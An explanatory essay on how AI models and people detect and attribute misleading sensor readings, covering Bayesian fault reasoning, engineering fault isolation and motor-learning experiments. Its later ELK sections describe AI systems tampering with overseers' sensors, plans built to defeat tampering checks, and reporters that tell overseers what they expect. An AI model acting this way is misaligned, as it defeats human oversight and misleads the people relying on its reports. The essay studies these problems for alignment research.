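# Can AI models tell when their own sensing channel is misleading them?

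## What it would mean for a model to know its sensor is wrong

An AI model that works from images, instrument readings or the results of software tools has no other contact with the world, and any of these inputs can be wrong. Engineers who build machines with sensors have dealt with this problem for decades through sensor validation, which means checking whether a reading can be trusted. Nobody programmed current AI models to represent the possibility that a camera is broken, so researchers first have to test whether a model distinguishes what its input shows from what is true, and whether it behaves differently when the two differ.

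Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block, guided by a camera above the table that sends it an image several times a second. Then the camera freezes, and the same frame keeps arriving, on time and in the right format, with the block on the left side of the table. If somebody moves the block to the right, the arm keeps reaching to the left and closing its gripper on air. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) fed frozen frames to two robot models. The models' commands at first stayed close to the ones they gave with a working camera, then drifted away as the frame aged.

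The camera in this story is a sensing channel, which is any path by which facts about the world reach a model. A thermometer and the answer to a database query are other examples. The world state is how things are, regardless of what the channel reports; here, the block is on the right. The appearance is what the input shows at face value, which here is a block on the left. A channel fault is a failure, degradation or manipulation that makes the channel report something other than the world state. Knowing that the sensor is wrong would mean, roughly, distinguishing the appearance from the world state and attributing the difference to the camera. A robot that had stopped relying on any of its inputs, or one that reached to the right by luck, would not qualify.

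### States, observations and beliefs

The usual formal treatment comes from research on planning under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. The paper models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot cannot see the state of the world, s. An action a changes the state to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), which describes how the world behaves. The robot then receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), which describes how its sensors behave.

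From these the robot computes a belief b, which is a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief by this rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor O then raises the probability of states that explain the new observation well and lowers the probability of the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the robot does this correctly, the belief contains all the information about the present state that can be learned from the robot's past actions and observations.

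A world event, such as somebody moving the block, changes the state s but not the observation model O, since a working camera shows the block wherever it is. A channel fault changes O. Once the camera has frozen, it returns the frame with the block on the left with probability 1, wherever the block is. A robot that used this new O would multiply the probability of every state by the same factor, which would cancel out. Its belief would then change only through the transition model T, spreading slowly as the chance grew that something had moved.

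A robot that keeps using the old O does much worse. Suppose that under O, the camera shows the block on the correct side 95% of the time. Each repeat of the frame then multiplies the odds for "left" by 19, though T lowers them somewhat to account for the chance that the block has moved. The robot calculates correctly but becomes more confident in a false belief.

Russell and Norvig (2002), in a draft textbook chapter called *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, work through a similar problem with a robot's battery meter. The meter reads 5, meaning full, twenty times in a row, and then 0. If the robot's model of the meter allows only small errors, a reading of 0 from a full battery is next to impossible under that model. A suddenly empty battery, however unlikely, is then the better explanation, and after a second 0 the robot is almost certain of it. Their first repair is to give the meter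 a 3 percent chance of reading 0 when the battery is full. If, for illustration, the battery has a one-in-a-thousand chance of emptying at any step and then stays empty, a single 0 now raises the probability that it is empty to about 3 percent, two in a row to a little over half, and three to about 97 percent. The repair therefore handles a brief fault, but if the meter has failed permanently, the robot still becomes almost certain that a full battery is empty.

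Russell and Norvig add another hidden variable for whether the meter is broken, with a small chance of breaking at each step and no chance of repair. In their example, a run of zero readings drives the probability of "broken" to nearly 1, while the estimate of the charge declines at the normal rate. The hidden state is now a pair (w, c), where w is the condition of the world and c is the condition of the channel. A world event changes w and a fault changes c, but both can produce the same readings. Nicholson and Brady (2013), in *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks*, added the same kind of variable for light-beam sensors that tracked a robot. Given incorrect sensor data, their basic network could infer only that the evidence was impossible. Adding a node for "working or defective" allowed the network to explain the data as the result of a defective sensor.

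A system with no c has to attribute every odd reading to something in the world. In a hand-built network, a designer can see and fix this flaw. In a large neural network, nobody specified w or c, and whether training has produced anything that does the job of c is an empirical question.

### Where an error starts, and what kind of fault it is

A surprising input can be accurate. *VLM-DEWM*, a 2026 paper on robots in manufacturing, describes a gripper that drops an object while carrying it. The model controlling the robot sees only the current image, which shows an empty gripper. Without a memory of the moment before, it cannot tell whether the robot placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up. In the experiments, such models consistently mistook the drop for a successful placement. The camera was working and showed a real change, but the models lacked the history they needed to interpret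 it.

The model's own processing can also go wrong when nothing is wrong with the world or the channel. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent receives a correct observation that a knife is on the countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure when models count things in doctored pictures. The correct count is often readable halfway through the model's computation, before the familiar count replaces it. A model can also invent an observation, which, once written down, looks much like one that came through the camera.

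Attribution here means deciding whether a surprise comes from the world, the sensing channel or the model's own mistake, and it matters how common each cause is. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the point where the error entered. In 71 runs, that point was in the agents' own goals, plans, context and memory, and in 10 it was in the interface through which they act and observe. A language model did the annotation, and nobody had sabotaged the tools, so these proportions would not carry over to a robot with a loose cable. But in the setting studied, an agent that blamed its tools for every surprise would usually have been wrong.

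Some channel faults are easier to notice than others. Noise and loss are often visible in the output, as a blurred or black image or a timeout message from a tool. A plausible wrong value looks normal, and so does a frozen frame. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, produced plausible wrong values by changing a number in a tool's result by 20 to 60 percent or dropping one element from a list, while keeping the format intact. When a fault that looks normal comes without an error message, it is a silent failure.

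Deliberate manipulation is even worse, because somebody chooses the wrong value to match what the observer expects, as in the thought experiment of a vault whose camera still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. One example is measurement tampering, which means making measurements show a good outcome that has not occurred. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to agents, also separates attacks by outside adversaries from failures that arise when an agent interacts with its tools and surroundings. The distinction is useful because the way a broken meter fails does not depend on the checks around it, so a second meter helps, whereas an adversary can alter both.

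### What goes into the models, and how researchers look inside

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A connecting part converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens, the pieces it divides text into. The language model then processes the image and words together in a single sequence. Designs vary. In Qwen3-VL, one of the models that *CueClash* (2026) examines, the first three layers of the language model also receive extra features from inside the vision encoder.

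A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The ones that Suh and colleagues tested had a scene camera on the workspace and a wrist camera on the arm. Some versions also received proprioception, the robot's reading of its own current state, though not all VLAs do. A model can detect a misleading sensor only if something contradicts it. Proprioception can provide that contradiction, because a live reading of the arm's joints can conflict with a frozen picture of the arm.

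A tool-using agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes a tool call, such as a request for an account balance. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the conversation and writes its next step. In many such agents, no separate component keeps a belief about the state of the world, so the model has to work it out each time from the growing history of actions and observations. A wrong balance enters this history in the same form as a correct one. An error message is also added as text, but it contains information about the channel itself.

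Each processing step, or layer, of a model produces numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They fit it on hidden states from inputs with known labels, then test it on other labeled examples. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts how researchers have used probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences and the truth or falsity of statements. The probe in *ProbeAct* (2026) reads the three-dimensional positions of objects from a VLA's hidden states. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) fits separate probes to the vision encoder and to the image and text portions of the language model, which helps locate where information gets lost.

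The usual measure of a probe or any other detector is the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random case with the property than to a random case without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 ranks about 91 in 100 such pairs correctly. The AUROC does not determine what score should trigger an alarm or how many false alarms will result.

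A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) takes two images with different correct answers, inserts hidden states from the model's run on one into its run on the other, and measures whether the answer changes.

### Four abilities that can come apart

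"The model knows its camera is broken" can mean that the model represents the fault internally, detects that something is wrong, attributes the problem to the camera, or acts on it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Evidence of representation is a probe that recovers the world state, or its mismatch with the appearance, when the appearance suggests a different state. The evidence is stronger if an intervention supports it. A probe for "the image is black" recovers only the appearance. With the frozen camera, the probe would have to recover the block's actual position or the fact that the image is out of date, and some other input would have to carry that information.

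*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) comes close to such a test. It uses pairs of simulated videos in which one shows the outcome of a physical event and the other hides it behind a wall or stops too early to show it. Probes on the hidden states of a small Qwen model distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on sets of scenes they had not trained on. Adding or subtracting a single direction in the hidden states made the model decline to answer more or less often, so the signal has some influence on behaviour. Yet without a prompt that invited it to say "I don't know", the model declined only 28 percent of the unanswerable questions, so it represented the difference but showed little detection in its output. This signal concerns evidence missing from an accurate video, and it may be harder for a model to represent that a video is false.

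A model shows that it has detected a fault by flagging a problem, hesitating or asking questions more often when the fault is present than when there is no fault. Any rate of "noticing" therefore needs to be reported with the rate in fault-free trials. Kraishan's agents treated a tool result as a problem in 26.8 percent of the trials in which the experimenter had injected no fault, partly because the simulated tools produce real errors of their own.

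The battery robot with the naive meter model has detection without attribution, because it responds to the zeros at once but treats the battery as their cause. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) describes the general difficulty for industrial plants. When a reading departs too far from its predicted value, the system can raise an alarm, but the alarm alone does not show whether the sensor is faulty or only appears to be. To test for attribution, an experimenter has to produce the same surprising appearance in two ways, such as by moving the block and by editing the image, and give the model enough other evidence to tell which happened. A model that attributes correctly will identify the actual cause in each case.

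A model can also blame its sensing channel for failures the channel did not cause. The agents in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) write lessons for themselves after each task. When the records of their work were incomplete or garbled, they correctly noticed the damage but wrongly blamed it for their failures. A detector for this misplaced blame fired in 119 of 150 cases, compared with 20 of 150 when the records were clean. The resulting lessons were about distrusting logs and did not help with later tasks.

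Even when a model's output raises the right suspicion, the model may continue as before. Pramono and colleagues examined a Qwen model's confident answers to unanswerable video questions. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and in 24 percent of these cases the reasoning expressed doubt but the answer did not. Something flagged a deviation in 31 percent of the failed multi-agent runs, but the response never removed the error.

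Acting on a fault means discounting the bad reading, consulting another source, or stopping. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, distinguish pragmatic actions, which advance the goal, from epistemic ones, which reduce uncertainty about the present state. Checking the blind spot before changing lanes and moving the wrist camera over the table to look at the block again are both epistemic. An epistemic action aimed at the doubtful channel is about the best behavioural evidence that a model knows its sensor is wrong. A change of plan alone is weak evidence. In Kraishan's trials, models with extended reasoning changed plan after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often than their counterparts without it, but they noticed the fault 9.3 points less often and recovered the task no more often.

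## When evidence can separate a faulty sensor from a changed world

Some sensor faults produce exactly the same readings as a change in the world would. No observer could tell from those readings alone which had happened, so a model that can't tell has made no mistake. Before judging how well models attribute errors, it therefore helps to know what an ideal observer could conclude from the same evidence.

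### The odds of a fault against an event

Take a reading r and two possible explanations, a channel fault F and an event in the world E. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(F | r) ÷ P(E | r) = [P(F) ÷ P(E)] × [P(r | F) ÷ P(r | E)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more common such faults are than such events. The second is the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often the fault produces this reading than the event does.

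Suppose a camera watches a warehouse shelf that should be full, but the image shows it empty. At any given check, the camera has a fault with probability 1 in 1,000, and one fault in ten makes it show an empty shelf, perhaps by returning an old frame. A theft has probability 1 in 100,000 and always leaves the shelf looking empty. (These figures are invented.) The prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a fault and the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of theft, so the odds are still 10 to 1 that the cause is a fault, and calling the police every time this image appeared would be a mistake ten times in eleven.

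The image is ten times more likely after a theft than after a camera fault, but a fault is still the more probable explanation because thefts are so much rarer. If thefts were as common as camera faults, the same image would make theft ten times more probable than a fault. A single reading rarely identifies its cause. For example, a wind gauge reads zero both when it is jammed and when it is working in calm air. The observer also needs to know how often sensors fail. A model that saw few broken cameras in training may in effect start with the wrong prior odds, and could then reach the wrong answer even if it reasons correctly.

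The calculation also compares only the explanations somebody has listed. If the staff moved the stock to another aisle, neither F nor E is true, but the formula still returns 10 to 1. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, point out that the standard Bayesian method can put high confidence in a listed fault when the real fault is missing from the list. They therefore run a statistical test on each explanation by itself before comparing any of them. The test checks whether the explanation's predictions differ from the actual readings by about as much as its assumed noise implies. An explanation that fails gets a likelihood of zero, and if they all fail, the algorithm goes back to treating them as equally probable. Any practical threshold for the test will sometimes reject the true explanation.

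### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose a weight sensor under the shelf also reads empty, and that it errs one time in 1,000 whether or not the camera is faulty. A camera fault would explain the readings only if the weight sensor had also erred, and the combined probability is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The probability of a theft and two correct readings is about 1 in 100,000. The odds now favour theft by 100 to 1, a shift by a factor of 1,000 from the second reading.

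The weight sensor is just as useful when its reading contradicts the camera's. If it reads full, and false "full" readings are as rare as false "empty" ones, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that the camera is faulty.

This calculation multiplies the two error rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose both sensors send their readings through the same network box. The box fails with probability 1 in 100,000, and one failure in ten makes both sensors read empty. That adds 1 in a million to the earlier 1 in 10 million chance that both sensors wrongly read empty, so the odds in favor of theft fall from 100 to 1 to about 9 to 1. The shared box removes most of the evidence the weight sensor added, even though it fails a hundred times less often than the camera.

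Adding more sensors that report through the same box can never raise the odds for theft above 10 to 1, because that kind of failure makes them all read empty together. A guard who walks over to look, and who is mistaken one time in 1,000, raises the odds to about 9,000 to 1. The guard's eyes are no better than the weight sensor, but they help more because they don't depend on the box.

Repeated readings from one sensor follow the same rule. In a classic planning puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and listening correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. One listen gives odds of about 6 to 1, and a second that agrees raises them to 32 to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on this puzzle. When the model had to keep track of its beliefs in prose, it opened a door without listening in all 40 games and won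 32. When a separate program did the Bayesian arithmetic and gave it the probabilities, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and won 38. A later run of that setup won only 21 of 25 games, so it is uncertain whether the program improved the success rate, though it clearly led the model to listen more. The second listen raises the odds this much only because the puzzle makes each error independent of the last. Repeated readings from a microphone stuck on one answer would add no evidence, like those from the frozen camera.

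### How engineers find the faulty sensor

If two equally reliable thermometers in a room read 20 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third thermometer also reads 20, the one reading 25 is probably wrong. Engineers call noticing that there is a fault "fault detection" and working out where it is "fault isolation". *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a paper on car engines, defines fault isolation as locating the root cause. Engineers call installing several identical sensors and taking a majority vote of their readings "hardware redundancy".

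Voting among sensors fails when most of them are wrong. Methods that compute a single best estimate of a system's state generally assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, according to *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023). The method in that paper allows the attacker to control all but one, provided the untouched sensors carry enough information to reconstruct the state. In return, it gives a weaker answer, a set of possible states guaranteed to contain the true one, which for the thermometers might be "20 or 25".

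Extra sensors also cost money and add weight, so many modern systems use analytical redundancy instead. They calculate what a sensor ought to read from other measurements and from what is known about the system. The difference between the actual reading y and the prediction ŷ is called a residual:

r = y − ŷ

*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains that a residual is ideally zero when nothing is wrong. In practice, noise and errors in the model make it nonzero, so engineers use statistical tests to decide when it has changed enough to matter.

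*A Robust Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis scheme based on Recursive Dempster-Shafer Combination Rule* (2022) models each monitored sensor's reading as a weighted sum of the other sensors' readings and the control signals, plus a term for noise and whatever the sum fails to capture. The sum excludes the sensor being predicted, because otherwise a false reading would help to predict itself. But that sensor still contributes to the predictions for other sensors, so one broken sensor can disturb several residuals (the differences between readings and predictions). To isolate the fault, engineers look at which residuals have moved and which have stayed near zero.

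Consider a water tank with a pump that fills it and an outlet that drains it. There are meters on both flows, a level gauge, and a pressure sensor at the bottom. Three checks are available. The pump's speed predicts the inflow, the pressure predicts the level, and the two flows together predict how fast the level changes. Different causes disturb different checks:

| Cause | Inflow against pump speed | Level against pressure | Change in level against flows |
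|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter is wrong | disturbed | normal | disturbed |
| Level gauge drifts | normal | disturbed | disturbed |
| Outflow meter reads too low | normal | normal | disturbed |
| Tank leaks | normal | normal | disturbed |

The first two causes each produce a distinct pattern, but the last two, a channel fault and a real loss of water, produce the same one. In both, the level falls faster than the meters can account for, so the monitoring system detects a problem but cannot determine which of the two caused it.

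A second outflow meter would help. Engineers can sometimes do without one by combining their existing equations in new ways to produce residuals that respond to different sets of faults, as the engine paper does for a turbocharged engine. Such relations also exist outside physics. For example, the counts that a database tool returns for the parts of a table should add up to its count for the whole.

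### Testing the system instead of watching it

An easier way to settle the question about the tank is to stop the pump and close the outlet. If the level keeps falling, the tank leaks. If it holds steady, the outflow meter was reading too low. Watching the tank in normal operation for another week would produce more of the same ambiguous data.

Kong and colleagues use a simple example to show why passive monitoring can fail. A machine has two controls, and two hypotheses about it differ only in whether the second control works at full or half strength. If the operator never uses that control, both hypotheses will always predict the same readings. The paper defines diagnosability as, roughly, the average gap between the predictions of the true hypothesis and those of its closest rival, relative to the noise. When diagnosability is zero for a given sequence of commands, no amount of data collected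 under those commands will separate the two. The paper's algorithm therefore chooses commands that widen the gap. In simulations of a two-tank water system and a satellite orbiting Mars, it made fewer wrong identifications than passive monitoring and reached its answers sooner.

The faults in those simulations affect how the system moves, not its sensors, but the same reasoning applies to sensor faults. While a robot's arm and everything around it stay still, a frozen camera and a working one send the same picture, so the likelihood ratio is 1 even after an hour of footage. If the robot moves its arm through the field of view, a working camera will almost certainly show a different image, while a frozen one will not.

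Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, consider faults both in how a system moves and in the equation that links its state to its measurements. They note that noise and model error can hide a small fault in routine operation because routine commands barely bring out its effects. Their method starts with a list of candidate faults and searches for the sequence of inputs, each limited in size, that makes the hardest fault to detect as detectable as possible. It beat passive methods on a simulated mechanical system. But it requires an accurate mathematical model of the system and a list of possible faults, and a language model reading camera images normally has neither in explicit form.

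### When every channel agrees on something false

All these methods work only if a fault changes what some channel reports under some action. If each possible reading has the same probability under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds after any number of readings. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove a version of this for hidden states. If two states are equally likely to produce each observation, and equally likely to follow from any earlier state, a correct observer will assign them equal belief after any history. An observer who reasons further and becomes more confident in one of them has made an error.

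An accidental fault is unlikely to be this thorough, but deliberate tampering might be. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers this problem in AI systems that tamper with their overseers' sensors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about facts its overseers cannot observe.) In its extreme case, an AI has secretly built tiny machines to replace the objects in a room with convincing fakes. If somebody breaks an egg to check, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. In a more realistic case, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, including any that its overseers added as a check.

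Experiments have a similar weakness, because overseers learn nothing from them if the AI also controls the instruments that record the result or the equipment that carries out the test. If the overseers ask an AI to propose the experiment, it may propose one that itself involves tampering and makes a normal room look suspicious. The center presents these as possible failures and does not estimate how likely they are, but their possibility means that readings alone cannot provide a general guarantee. If tampering is consistent across every channel, evidence of it has to come from elsewhere, such as the internal states of the system that did the tampering or knowledge of who had access to the sensors.

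### How people assign movement errors

People have to solve a related problem whenever a movement goes wrong. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) describes someone who throws a stone and sees it fall short, either because the stone is heavier than it seemed or because the arm is weaker. Both explanations call for more effort on the next throw with the same arm and stone, so that throw won't show which one the nervous system has adopted, but switching arms or stones will. If the nervous system attributes the error to the stone, the correction should carry over to the other arm, and if it attributes the error to the arm, the correction should carry over to other stones.

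Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with 30 students in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task*. Each student used their right hand to carry a cup containing 120 grams of water to a target light several times in a row. Before the last movement, the experimenters pumped out the water. Somebody whose arm is still prepared for a full cup will lift an empty one too high, and the height of this error shows how much weight the arm was prepared for.

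For that last movement, 11 of the students switched to the left hand and to an identical second cup. The other 19 switched only the hand in one session and only the cup in another, 24 hours apart. When both changed, 16 percent of the learned weight carried over, compared with 41 percent when only the hand changed and 74 percent when only the cup changed. Subtracting the 16 percent leaves about 24 percent of the learning tied to the cup and 57 percent tied to the hand. The three parts add up to 98 percent, which suggests that the split is real, although the 16 percent came from the separate group of 11.

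The students' nervous systems did divide the error between body and world, but the division looks wrong. More than half the learning stayed with the hand, even though what the students had to learn was the weight of the cup. They knew the two cups were identical, and because the cups were transparent, they watched the water go in and out.

One explanation is that the nervous system starts by assuming that errors are more likely to come from the body than from the world. Berniker and Kording built a Bayesian model that splits errors between the two, and compared it with published experiments. It fitted them best when it treated the body as more changeable than the world. For reaches in a rotating room, the model's average error was 3.8 millimetres, compared with 16.7 for a version that attributed every error to the body and 10.0 for one that attributed every error to the world. Its advantage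 over the world-only version was much smaller for reaches with a weight strapped to the arm (16.5 millimetres against 17.3).

The priors also seem to depend on the situation. When people learn to reach while holding a robot handle that pushes against them, little of the learning remains after they let go, so they apparently blame mostly the unfamiliar robot. *Motor Control*, a commentary on an experiment in which both hands steered one cursor, reports that the non-dominant hand made more of the correction and adapted more afterwards. Follow-up tests traced this to which hand had recently made more errors. An observer who follows the odds rule would similarly blame the part with the worse record.

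People also sometimes attribute errors to a sensory channel that is working. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*, a review, describes a study in which a force disturbed people's movements without creating any conflict between their senses. The participants recalibrated their senses anyway, as a Bayesian model had predicted, because they could not be certain where the error came from.

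Before the brain can use one sense to check another, it has to determine whether both signals came from the same event. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) presented flashes and tones to 19 people, at the same or different positions, and asked where each had come from. A flash pulled the apparent position of the tone towards it, and the pull weakened as the distance between them increased. A model that weighed the possibility of one cause against two on every trial explained 97 percent of the variation in the responses. When the model instead always merged the two signals, it explained only 56 percent of the variation in how the pull changed with distance.

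*Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning* (Kim, Chua and Hu, 2025) applied the same idea to something very close to a channel fault. Sixteen adults reached for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor on a screen. On every other trial, the cursor's path could be rotated away from the hand's true path by 2 or 4 degrees, about the size of people's ordinary reaching errors. On the next reach, participants corrected by about 0.6 degrees for every degree of rotation. They corrected by 0.02 degrees for every degree of their own random error, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

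The two kinds of error look alike on the screen, so the participants must have had other evidence about where the hand had gone. In the paper's model, that evidence is the felt position of the arm and an internal copy of the command sent to it. The model uses both to calculate the probability that the cursor was perturbed, and scales the correction accordingly. It fitted all 16 participants better than three rival models did. In these rotation trials, participants separated a false display from their own mistakes, but the trials did not test whether people can distinguish a false display from a target that has really moved.

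## Why training a model to report hidden facts is hard

When an AI's actions have fooled every sensor, the AI may be the best remaining source of evidence about what happened. If it correctly predicted what the cameras would show afterwards, some part of its computation probably represented how its actions affected them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such an AI to report what it has worked out, a problem known as ELK.

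### The diamond in the vault

Their example is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and mechanical defences that no person could operate them well, so the owners train an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, and the system carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. They judge only the footage, because the actions are often too complicated to follow.

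One sequence of actions might trap the burglar. Another might let the burglar take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows a film of the diamond still in the room. Both plans produce the same footage, so people would approve both.

The predictor has to treat the two plans differently, though, because it must take the screen into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues say that in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions. Another is that the model understands the words in the question well enough to answer correctly in easier cases.

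The owners want only a straight answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without finding out how the tampering works.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. The developers train the reporter on cases where people can be confident about what happened, such as plans made by a weak AI whose tampering is easy to spot, and hope it will also answer correctly about plans people can't judge.

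Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and puts it into words. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

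| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A burglar takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A burglar takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The training data can include only the first two rows, since people would label the third one wrongly. Including the third row with its wrong label would give the human simulator a higher score than the translator, because the simulator would reproduce the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the two reporters score equally well even when every label is correct.

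They reject a proposed solution if anyone can describe a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong reporter. They set this standard because a method that works on present systems might stop working on more capable ones, with little warning.

### Adding more sensors

Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent cameras but don't want to depend on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any number of cameras. They also don't want the owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

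A cleverer version trains the predictor to predict only the main camera, while the people who label the training cases also see readings from other sensors, such as a hidden microphone and a seismograph. The labellers can then recognise some thefts that the camera misses. A reporter that simulates somebody watching only the camera will get those cases wrong and be penalised in training, but the direct translator will not.

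The Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault story, has a counterexample to this approach too. Training could produce a better human simulator, which also predicts the hidden sensors' readings and works out what a person would conclude from all the sensors. A capable system might notice the hidden sensors without being told where they are, or infer their positions from what the developers have done before. This reporter would score perfectly in training but fail once tampering fooled all the sensors, including the hidden ones. The extra sensors are valuable because they make undetected tampering harder, but the translator and the improved simulator would still score equally well in training.

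In another variant, developers train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description, then ask it about many sensors that were never built. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model can tell which sensors exist, a description of an imaginary one is mainly evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and the model's prediction may reflect that. Even a sensible prediction might not help, because if the AI would have found and altered the imaginary sensor along with the others, the altered reading is arguably the correct answer.

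The center also considered judging a room by how quickly an AI could produce evidence of tampering in it, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes less work than faking it. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo, and that undoing them exposes the tampering. An AI could then expose 200 steps of tampering in 10 steps, but it would need 200 steps to expose 2,100. It could make an untouched room look suspicious by tampering with it for little more than 100 steps, so the heavily tampered room would look safer than the untouched one.

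### Looking for visible tampering nearby

A burglar who puts up a screen has to choose what to show on it. Showing the diamond floating in mid-air would take almost the same actions, but anyone watching would know something was wrong. This suggests a test that needs no new sensors and no understanding of the plan. The developers make small changes to the plan's sequence of actions and look at the predicted footage. If a slightly different plan leads to obvious tampering, they reject the original too, even though its own footage looks fine. They could also interrupt a plan halfway, after the tampering has started but before it is hidden.

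The counterexample is a plan that stops working if anyone changes it. The AI first calculates a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that almost any change to the list would alter. It then installs a device that cuts the power to the AI's motors if the actions don't match the code. Changing action 34,279 should put a different film on the screen, but instead the device cuts the power and no tampering takes place, so all the neighbouring plans look innocent.

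That case is far-fetched, but the center also gives a more ordinary one. In a chaotic environment, an AI may have to prepare early for something it will do much later, so changing only the later action makes the plan fail rather than exposing the tampering. The covert plan and its visible counterpart might still be abstractly similar, but they would look unrelated as lists of motor commands. A filter of this kind would probably catch much of the simple tampering, but it would miss the brittle plans, and the search procedure would then choose among those.

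### A formal version of the problem

Arguments by counterexample can continue indefinitely, because somebody can always propose another training method. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove a limit for a whole class of methods. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between variables represent causal influence. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and a utility variable is the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has access to the variable's value when it chooses.

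The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a station's report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and chooses an answer D. The sunshine, Y, influences the measurements but does not appear in the report. A variable is observable at a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise, so the measurements are observable to the AI and the sunshine is latent.

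The developers also have observable and latent variables, and "latent" in ELK means latent for whoever is asking the question. Since the developers can't see the sunshine, the training score U can't depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. Even people who have the same data as a model may still infer less from it. A drone might stream its laser distance measurements to a human operator who can't interpret them. The shapes of nearby objects are then latent for both, but the drone can infer them far better.

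The paper represents a change in conditions, such as a move to a hotter country, as a new probability distribution for some of the variables. An agent is a rule that supplies a policy (a way of choosing answers) for every such change. The agent is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest expected score. No real system meets this standard, but the paper uses it to exclude failures caused by lack of skill from its theorems.

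### The jammed wind gauge

After training, the weather agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the real wind, because somebody checks its answers against another station, a robustly capable agent will stop repeating the gauge's reading. It will instead estimate the wind from the temperature, the rainfall and how windy the place usually is. This is a good way to handle a channel fault.

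If the example is changed so that the graders rely on the jammed gauge and don't know it is jammed, an agent that aims to match their judgment will answer "no wind". This agent may have the same information about the fault as the honest agent, and the two gave the same answers before the gauge jammed. If it also controlled a wind turbine, it could set the blades correctly for the real wind while still reporting no wind.

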